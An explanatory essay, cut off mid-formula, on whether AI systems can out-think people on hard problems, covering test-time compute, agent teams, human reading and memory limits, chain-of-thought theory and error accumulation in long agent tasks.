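# Can AI systems think about a problem on a scale no person can match, and would that help with complex problems?

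## The claim and the argument behind it

Whoever runs a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can choose how much computation to spend on each answer. They can let the model write pages of working before it answers, ask it the same question a thousand times, or set many copies to work on parts of a single job. People can't vary their own effort nearly as much. This difference is the basis for the claim that an AI system can put more reasoning into one problem than any person can, and that this would help people better understand complex problems such as diseases, economies, and open questions in mathematics.

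Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the best-known version of the claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asked readers to suppose a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He wrote that the computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he put its population at 50 million. Anthropic sells such systems, and Amodei concedes in the 2024 essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-hours of work every hour, or about 5,000 working years, if their work were as good as a person's.

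The argument behind the claim has four premises:

1. A person's thinking on any one problem has a low ceiling.
2. A machine's ceiling rises when somebody pays for more computation.
3. More computation gives better answers.
4. What holds complex problems back is a shortage of thinking.

Hardly anyone disputes that a person can do only a limited amount of thinking about a problem. That a machine can do more when companies spend more is close to a plain fact about how they already run these systems. OpenAI, for example, kept around 10,000 copies working on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. More computation plainly gives better answers to some questions, but people disagree about which ones and how much the answers improve. The main disagreement is over the last premise,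 because a machine could think about a question for the equivalent of a thousand years and still be unable to answer it if nobody has collected the data.

In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization, since every invention and theory had to come through a human mind. That is true, but every theory in physics also depended on instruments, so we can't tell from this whether brain power or instruments were scarce.

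Amodei's argument is more careful than his slogan suggests. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else the task needs. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Similarly, particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He gives gene editing as an example where more intelligence could have helped. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes in general. If the delay was a failure to make the connection, more and better thinkers would have shortened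 it. Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can do at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them over time.

Some readers think he is too cautious. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter argues that scale alone could make a huge number of intractable computational problems tractable, given 10¹⁵ times the energy production and computers a million times more efficient. Together, these would provide 10²¹ times as much computation. For a problem that requires twice as much computation with each added element, that increase would allow only about 70 more elements. Whether scale is enough depends on how quickly a problem's difficulty grows with its size, which varies enormously between problems.

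The history of science should offer some evidence, since the number of scientists has been growing for two centuries. In 2014 an online reading group discussed Bostrom's book, and commenters on *Superintelligence 5*, the group's notes on one chapter, argued about whether more scientists had led to more progress. One commenter had counted significant advances using four different lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, which would leave the total flat, and blamed organisation, saying the scientific community can't absorb most of what its members find. Another participant, who had worked on the material graphene, replied that scientists do the easy experiments first. The early ones could be wired up by hand, and each one after that was harder.

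These explanations have different consequences for AI. If organisation is the problem, a system that shares its findings better than journals do might avoid it. If the easy discoveries have already been made, machines too will need more thinking for each new one. The thread doesn't establish which explanation is right. The commenter gave the counts without the data behind them, and another participant pointed out that each explanation fits the observed facts.

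The claim also uses the word "understand", but people can solve a problem without fully understanding the solution. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted what he says is a proof, worked out with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the full argument exists as computer code that software can check step by step, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand it.

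### Sooner, more, or better

"More thinking" can mean the same thinking done sooner, more thinking in total, or better thinking. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a system that does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, describes a system that is at least as fast as a person but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The reading group's notes compare the three types to ways of being a better baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

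Faster systems and more copies both produce more thinking per day, but they aren't interchangeable. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, each of which takes a person a day of thought and needs the result of the step before. A system ten times as fast as a person finishes in 100 days. A million copies at human speed take 1,000 days, the same as one person, because all but one of them are always waiting. If the steps were independent, 1,000 copies would finish in a day. A problem's serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another, and adding copies doesn't reduce it.

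For this reason *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast single mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, while the group also has to split up the task and communicate among its members. It gives one possible exception, that groups bring diverse knowledge and approaches, but partly withdraws it because a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. Bostrom thought the three kinds would converge in the long run, since each could eventually build the others, though in the short run they are good at different things.

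Bostrom notes that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons. That figure is a poor guide to how fast a language model reasons, because the model needs a vast number of operations for every word. Amodei's guess is more cautious, at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he adds that waiting for laboratories, people and other software to respond may slow the system further.

A recent case in mathematics bears on both how many minds work on a problem and how good they are. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces are mathematically sound. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that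 the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious showstoppers. He added that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s."

This is a very clear example of a problem that had too few people thinking about it. Witten sees the second part of the problem, the mass gap, differently. He sees no comparable work for a model to build on and guesses that a solution is far off, though he allows that he may turn out to look foolish. Ten more people like Balaban might not help there. The mass gap may still need more thinking, but of a kind nobody has learned how to do yet, and it isn't obvious that a larger budget would produce it.

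### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It produces each token with a pass of computation through its network, so writing a longer text takes more computation. Researchers call the computation that a trained model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it, inference compute or test-time compute. They call using more of it to get better results test-time scaling or inference scaling. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish this from learning on the job, because scaling typically leaves no lasting change in the model after it answers.

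A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, a text for its own use, before it answers. *OpenAI o1 results*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known set of puzzle tests for AI, describes such models as having extra time to generate and refine this reasoning text. "Thinking" is a convenient but slightly misleading word for this. Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?* compares the broader family of methods to making an exam open-book more than to extending its time limit, because many of them add checks and outside help as well as time.

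The context window is the amount of text a model can attend to at once. It matters most for agents, which are models running in a loop with tools so that they can act, see what happened and carry on. A programming agent has to fit every file it opens and every test result it reads into its window. ODSC's *Scaling Inference Compute with Coding Agent Teams* describes how the window fills fast, the model's attention degrades, and the work slows before the task is done. One way around this is to have several agents divide or share one job as an agent team, which the press often calls a swarm.

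A verifier then has to judge the output. It can be a program that runs the code to see if it works, a proof checker, a vote among answers, another model, or a person. Amanda Bertsch, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that extra computation helps most where there is an objectively correct response or a measurable way to tell better from worse. She said the most exciting gains were in code and mathematics. Extra computation helps less with poems and translations, where ranking is subjective.

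### From o1 to agent teams

People could get models to use more computation on an answer before reasoning models existed. In 2022, researchers at Google described how a prompt could get a model to write out its intermediate steps, and anyone could ask a chatbot the same question several times. The change came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more training and with more "time spent thinking". But its charts plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each similar gain in accuracy required multiplying the amount of computation.

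In the same announcement, OpenAI reported results on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. Its earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. A vote among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Moving from GPT-4o to o1 therefore added more than nine correct answers, while a thousandfold increase in attempts added fewer than three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, biology and chemistry, a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. These are the company's own figures for a model that is now two years old, but the difference between the two tests is a reason not to assume that all extra computation helps equally.

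By the middle of 2025, every major laboratory had adopted the approach, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system*. ARC Prize found that accuracy rose as developers stacked methods together, while efficiency went "way down". It argued that a test score reported without its cost is marketing, because developers can buy more accuracy.

Developers now increase the amount of thinking AI systems do on a problem in three main ways. They can let a single model reason longer, writing more before it answers. They can run a model many times on the same question and choose among the results by vote or with some other verifier. They can also use agent teams, in which several copies of a model work on one job and can divide the work or pass results to one another.

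Teams are the newest of these to reach any size. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Wilson Lin described how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had set swarms of agents to build a web browser and then the database program SQLite from scratch. Cursor reported that better coordination in the SQLite experiment gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. By the autumn the practice was common in at least one laboratory, OpenAI. Its report of 18 November, summarised by Infobae in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026), found that two thirds of its researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure the amount of work, not its quality, and some of the researchers complained of "AI slop"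 that needed close review.

It is still unclear whether the gains continue with far more computation than is used today. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (James Tillman, 2026) distinguishes methods that improve a model's answers only up to the largest amount of computation per task used in training from methods that keep improving them past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. The claim that AI can think on a scale no person can match depends on compute extrapolation, because without it the amount of computation used in training limits the gains. Tillman believes that some models now show compute extrapolation, that it is more recent than test-time scaling in general, and that better handling of context and larger teams of agents will probably extend it. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is more doubtful about teams. He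 takes the technology seriously, but he doesn't expect large numbers of agents working in parallel to dramatically increase what AI can do.

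## How much a person can think about one problem

How much a person can think about a problem depends on how fast they take in and process information, how much they can hold in mind at once, and how many hours they have. Together these make up human bandwidth. Psychologists have been measuring the first two since at least the 1950s, and hours are easy to count, but it's harder to compare the results with what a machine does.

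### Rate

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the rate, about 10 bits a second for human behaviour. A bit is the information in the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 such answers are enough to pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have chosen from roughly a million things. They had a few seconds to think of one, so they produced 20 bits at a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

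Their main worked example is typing. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit. So the typist's rate is:

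2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply if they have to type random characters.

Typists might be slowed down by their fingers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. In one recent record, the competitor looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at about 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. Zheng told The New York Times (2024) that she expected professional video gamers to be much faster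 because their fingers move so quickly. But gamers choose from fewer keys than typists do, and she again got 10 bits a second.

"About 10" is a loose description of these results. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second, for pressing the right button in a laboratory test, to between 28 and 45 for reading English and up to 50 for recognising objects. The spread matters little for their comparison of behaviour with the senses. One eye has six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each can send about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. Behaviour therefore uses roughly one part in 100 million of what the senses can deliver.

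Critics mostly accept the arithmetic and object to what it leaves out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, explains that the rate counts only the uncertainty a person removes about the task's outcome, so it includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, argues that somebody sorting pictures of cats and dogs is also processing each scene in full colour and detail, though the final choice conveys only one bit.

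Zheng and Meister answer this kind of objection by saying that much of the detail is an illusion. People feel they see a whole room sharply because they can look at any part of it, but dinner guests who close their eyes are bad at describing the scene in front of them. This reply addresses what people take away from a scene, but it doesn't show that the brain does little work on it. Zheng and Meister don't believe that either, since they describe an "outer" brain that handles fast streams of sensation and movement.

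The figure of 10 bits per second is a reasonable estimate of how fast information passes into and out of a person during a task, but a very poor estimate of how much thinking they do in between. The distinction matters a great deal for hard problems. Suppose a chess player thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 possible moves. That choice carries 5 bits of information, so the player's rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A good Tetris player manages about 7 bits per second, roughly 800 times as much, but isn't thinking 800 times as hard.

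Zheng and Meister also observe that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and he called the reason they can't "a deep mystery". A company with 1,000 copies of a model can have them follow 1,000 lines of thought, although somebody still has to combine the results.

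Better hardware may not help people much. Elon Musk has said that the purpose of his brain-implant company, Neuralink, is to fix a "bandwidth problem", because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead. Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in brain implants, disputes the reasoning behind such predictions.

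### Span

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that it holds about seven chunks. A chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as one unit, such as the letters IBM. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan found that the limit averages about four when people can't rehearse the items or group them into larger units.

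The number also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people could recall about eight digits or nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about exactly what is limited, but Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put the usual limit at three or four items or well-learned chunks.

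They explain how people manage with so little working memory by borrowing the idea of a pointer from computer science, a stored address that gives the location of some information without containing it. On this view, working memory holds three or four pointers to things in long-term memory, and each can lead to a single colour or to a whole set of associated items, called a chunk. When a person needs the details, they unpack the chunk, which takes extra time and may take up several pointers.

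Expertise makes the chunks larger. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* describes classic studies in which chess masters remembered positions from real games far better than novices did, but were basically no better when the pieces were arranged at random. The masters had no more chunks in memory than the novices, but each of their chunks covered several pieces. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, tested this with 25 rated players and 25 people who didn't play. They showed each person a position for five seconds, asked them to rebuild it on an empty board, and repeated this several times. They counted pieces as a chunk if the person placed them together on two separate attempts. On positions from real games, the players' chunks differed from the non-players' in nearly every respect, and stronger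 players had larger chunks.

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found that experts keep some memory advantage even for random arrangements, where the classic studies suggested little or none. This fits the chunk theory, because a few familiar patterns will turn up in a random arrangement by chance.

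Practice can greatly increase a person's apparent memory span. Chase and Ericsson trained one person to recall strings of digits, and over two years his span rose from 7 digits to more than 80. They concluded that skilled people store material in long-term memory in a form they can retrieve almost immediately, so it serves as working memory.

An expert can therefore think about a complicated situation in a familiar field while holding only a few things in mind. The limit should matter most when a problem has many interacting parts and nobody has yet learned which ones belong together. Notes and diagrams help, but the person can still work on only a few parts at a time. A language model can have the text of a whole book in its context window, but this is less of an advantage than the amount of text suggests, because a model's attention degrades as the window fills and because chunks and tokens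 are very different units. What a chess master holds as one chunk might take a model a paragraph to describe.

### Duration

Working hours and reading speed roughly limit how much text a person can read. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. This average is lower than the 300 that textbooks had long given as normal, which was based partly on very easy passages and on ten students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brysbaert also cites a 2016 review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

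Take a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, and 0.75 words per token:

238 words per minute × 60 minutes × 2,000 hours ≈ 28.6 million words

28.6 million words ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 38 million tokens

A person reads about 19,000 tokens in an hour, 38 million in a working year and 1.5 billion in a 40-year career. That is about five tokens a second, so Amodei's guess that a model would work at 10 to 100 times human speed means roughly 50 to 500 tokens a second.

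Few people read for 40 hours a week, and careful reading is slower than 238 words a minute. Ronald Carver, a reading researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews, put reading to memorise at 138 words a minute, which would reduce a year of reading to about 22 million tokens. Reading may also be the wrong activity to count, because a model that reasons at length is mostly writing. According to The New York Times, people type 51 words a minute on average. A year of non-stop typing at that speed comes to about 8 million tokens, and hardly anyone can compose a difficult argument that fast. A model that writes 38 million tokens has therefore produced the equivalent of one year of reading or nearly five years of typing. Reading is the more cautious measure, because it equates the model's output with fewer years of human work.

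### Tokens and thoughts

Even so, a model that writes 38 million tokens may not have done a year's thinking, because a lot of human thinking doesn't use words. Zheng and Meister describe how memory champions remember long lists by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the route. People also recognise an object in about half a second, without describing it to themselves. A machine may have to write at great length to work out something a person sees at a glance. OpenAI's model o3, for example, generated about an encyclopaedia's worth of text on a single puzzle.

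The comparison can also understate the work behind a short answer, because a model does a vast number of operations for each token and none of them appear in the text.

Nobody knows how many tokens of a model's text equal a given amount of human thinking, so a small ratio of model writing to human reading means almost nothing. If a model writes twice as much as a person could read in a year, it may have done far less thinking than that person, or more. Large ratios are more informative. Suppose a model writes as much about one problem as a person could read in 10,000 working years, and 100 of its tokens are equivalent to one token of human reading. That would still equal 100 working years, which is more than anyone has. This calculation makes the strong assumption that later tokens are as useful as earlier ones.

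Someone who spends a year on a problem also learns to group its details into larger chunks, and can then think about things that would have been too much to hold in mind at the start. Inference scaling typically doesn't change a model in this way, so the model has to rely on notes and stored results to build on its earlier work.

### A person or a research field

A single person is also a fairly weak comparison for AI, because people rarely work on hard problems alone. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations used about 880,000 copy-hours in less than four days. If each copy did as much in an hour as one mathematician, that would be 440 working years. No mathematician could match that, but a field of 100 specialists could work the same number of hours in less than four and a half years. The AI's advantage over the field would be speed. The field would also have colleagues who disagree,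 a century or more of written results and, in the experimental sciences, instruments.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that it's unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already collective. They say that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy, and they describe that system as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

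They expect AI to develop in the same way, through large mixed societies of people and agents, and they think this has already begun inside single models. They report that in an earlier study, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a debate between several points of view in their chains of thought, and that encouraging this improved accuracy. If they're right, a data centre full of agents is more like an institution than a giant mind, and how well it works will depend on how its members are organised as well as how many there are.

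The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's work but finds this argument hollow. In a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he replies that groups also produce collective stupidity, and he thinks the diminishing returns in academic science suggest that collective intelligence doesn't really scale. He suggests that humanity may have reached its present state of knowledge because intelligence outweighed stupidity, and that the two may now cancel out, in which case agents trained on that knowledge might not get much further either. He says that nobody knows which story is true and that people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, though he admits he has just argued that way himself. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them, and all three of the essay's authors belong to a Google research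 team.

Holme is right that the analogy can't settle much. The scribe example shows that a system can do things its members don't understand, but failed bureaucracies had scribes too. His own evidence isn't decisive either, because falling returns in science are a sign of collective stupidity only if bad organisation causes them.

Limits on individuals also weaken a research field, because its members can share findings only as fast as they can read and talk. The same limit applies to anyone who has to check a machine's output. A person who did nothing but read could finish about 3,600 papers of 8,000 words each in a working year. In a field that publishes more than that, no one can read everything, and two related results may go unconnected for years because no one has read both papers. A machine could read them all in days. That might have shortened the delay over CRISPR, though the biologists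 may have had all the papers they needed and still missed the connection.

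## Longer reasoning by a single model

The simplest way to make a model think more is to let it write more before it answers. Writing also helps people think, but a language model depends on it much more, because a model that answers immediately can take only a fixed number of steps in a row.

### Why writing adds power

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, a transformer passes the text so far through every layer once, from bottom to top. A layer can do a vast number of operations at the same time, but it can use only the results from the layers below it. A model with 100 layers therefore takes 100 steps in a row for each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

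After the model writes a token, it reads that token along with the earlier text on its next pass. Each pass can therefore build on what the model worked out in the last one, and a model that writes 1,000 tokens can make 1,000 such passes in a row.

Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and someone gives a model a long list of swaps. Swapping the first and third cups gives C B A D E, and then swapping the second and fifth gives C E A D B. A model that writes down the order after every swap only has to make one swap at a time, however long the list is. A model that answers at once has to work out the final order within its layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would take about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But a longer list needs more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

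Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If a model doesn't write out intermediate steps, its depth limits how many serial steps it can take, and writing T steps raises that limit to T. In principle, a model that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can. Some of their conclusions rest on conjectures about computation that specialists widely believe but haven't proved.

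The researchers also trained transformers on four problems. One was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It splits easily into parallel parts, and a transformer with one layer could learn the simplest case without writing out its steps. The other problems were reshuffling items many times, repeatedly squaring a number, and working out the output of a logic circuit. On these, transformers that answered directly either needed a huge number of layers or failed, while those with fairly few layers succeeded if they wrote out their steps.

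*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the number of steps a model writes affects which problems it can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that 1,000 tokens of input allow about ten steps, writing adds little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can solve more serial problems. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result for longer chains. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as some fixed power of that length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that, with no limit on writing, a transformer can imitate any computer program by using the tokens it has written as memory.

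These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right internal settings. They don't show that training finds those settings, or that a real model won't make a mistake at the 400th swap. But they explain why a hard serial problem needs a long chain of thought, which no single pass can fully replace.

### With and without written reasoning

Researchers can measure how much a model does inside its layers by stopping it from writing anything, including a chain of thought (CoT), before its answer. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, with colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and other groups, used this method in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of questions. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take on tasks that the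 model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes, and time horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

With written reasoning, time horizons run to hours. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measured 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 100 times Redwood's figure. This ratio is a poor measure of what writing adds, because the two figures come from different models and different kinds of task. METR's tasks are mostly software jobs that a model does as an agent with tools, while most of Redwood's are short questions. The difference in growth rates is more informative, though it has some of the same problems. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with 182 days for METR's tasks. They think the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

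The three-minute figure is also out of date. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports its results on 37 of the question sets. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the tests were too easy to find its limit. The researchers added ten hypothetical harder sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That reduced their estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and would say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. This is a good objection, because the estimate depends heavily on the assumed scores.

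These abilities are also more uneven than an average shows. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly, but it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a similar kind of number grid.

The same model's scores with and without written reasoning give a better idea of where reasoning helps. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, Astra scored 89% without written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports 96% for the model's best setting. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 55% and 95%. The testers may not have used exactly the same questions, but that wouldn't easily explain a gain of 40 points on the puzzles and only 7 on the science questions. A model can probably answer many of the science questions from what it already knows, while it has to work out each puzzle.

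Some of the benefit of a longer text doesn't depend on its content. In some runs of the Astra test, the researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of a question. Adding 10 numbers raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 2 percentage points, 100 raised it by 9.5, and 500 by 12.4, but 1,000 did no better than 500. The numbers contain no hints, and the model didn't write them, so they couldn't record its intermediate results. They probably help by letting the model do more computation in parallel.

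The fixed number of layers is a design choice. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so it can take more steps in a row without writing more. According to a press report, Astra reuses layers in this way. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns that the reporter may have misunderstood the method, and he points out that making a model larger can also reduce how much it needs to write.

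Either change would move some of the thinking out of text that people can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes that companies measure thinking outside the text by the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text.

### Too little reasoning and too much

Models write more as problems get harder, as they should if harder problems need more steps, but this may not be enough to keep them accurate. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on problems whose size they could adjust. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, say whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list.

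The models wrote more on larger problems, but their accuracy still fell roughly exponentially with problem size. When they added lists of numbers, accuracy decayed over a length of about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, which had 47 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Doubling the parameters multiplied this length by about 1.6. The larger models got more answers right, but they didn't need noticeably fewer tokens.

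These models are small by today's standards, and an agent that can run a program would avoid the problem by using one to add the 500 numbers. The pattern matters more for reasoning that can't be handed over to a program.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Laber and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic problems fell as the chain of thought got longer, in some cases after rising at first. This suggests that each problem has a best length of reasoning, and researchers call going past it overthinking. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks that cause overthinking, such as simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. The Claude models they tested became more distracted as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but tended to mistake a question for a familiar problem it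 resembled.

Part of the explanation may be that a model that already has the right answer can only make its answer worse by continuing. Suppose each further step has a 1% chance of replacing the right answer with a wrong one, and the model never changes back. After 50 more steps, its chance of being right falls to about 61%.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that if a model misunderstands the question at the start of a single line of reasoning, it can recover only by going back and correcting itself, whereas a second attempt might start with a different idea. Longer reasoning therefore helps most when the model can tell that it has made a mistake.

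### Errors over a long task

The same arithmetic applies to an agent working through a long job. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, it has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task and a one in 23,000 chance of completing a 1,000-step task. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% would increase those chances to about 90% and 37%. An agent could get the same improvement by noticing and repairing nine out of ten of its mistakes. For very long tasks, the ability to recover from mistakes is therefore at least as valuable as getting each step right.

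In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) drew on METR's measurements to propose that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

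The model makes a prediction that anyone can check. Three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a combined chance of 0.8³, or 51%. The length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should therefore be about a third of the length it completes half the time. The exact figure is:

ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The measured difference between 50% and 80% horizons is larger than Ord's model predicts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The difference was even larger for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about one eleventh of its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

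Ord has since changed his mind. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted the measurements with a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is:

exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

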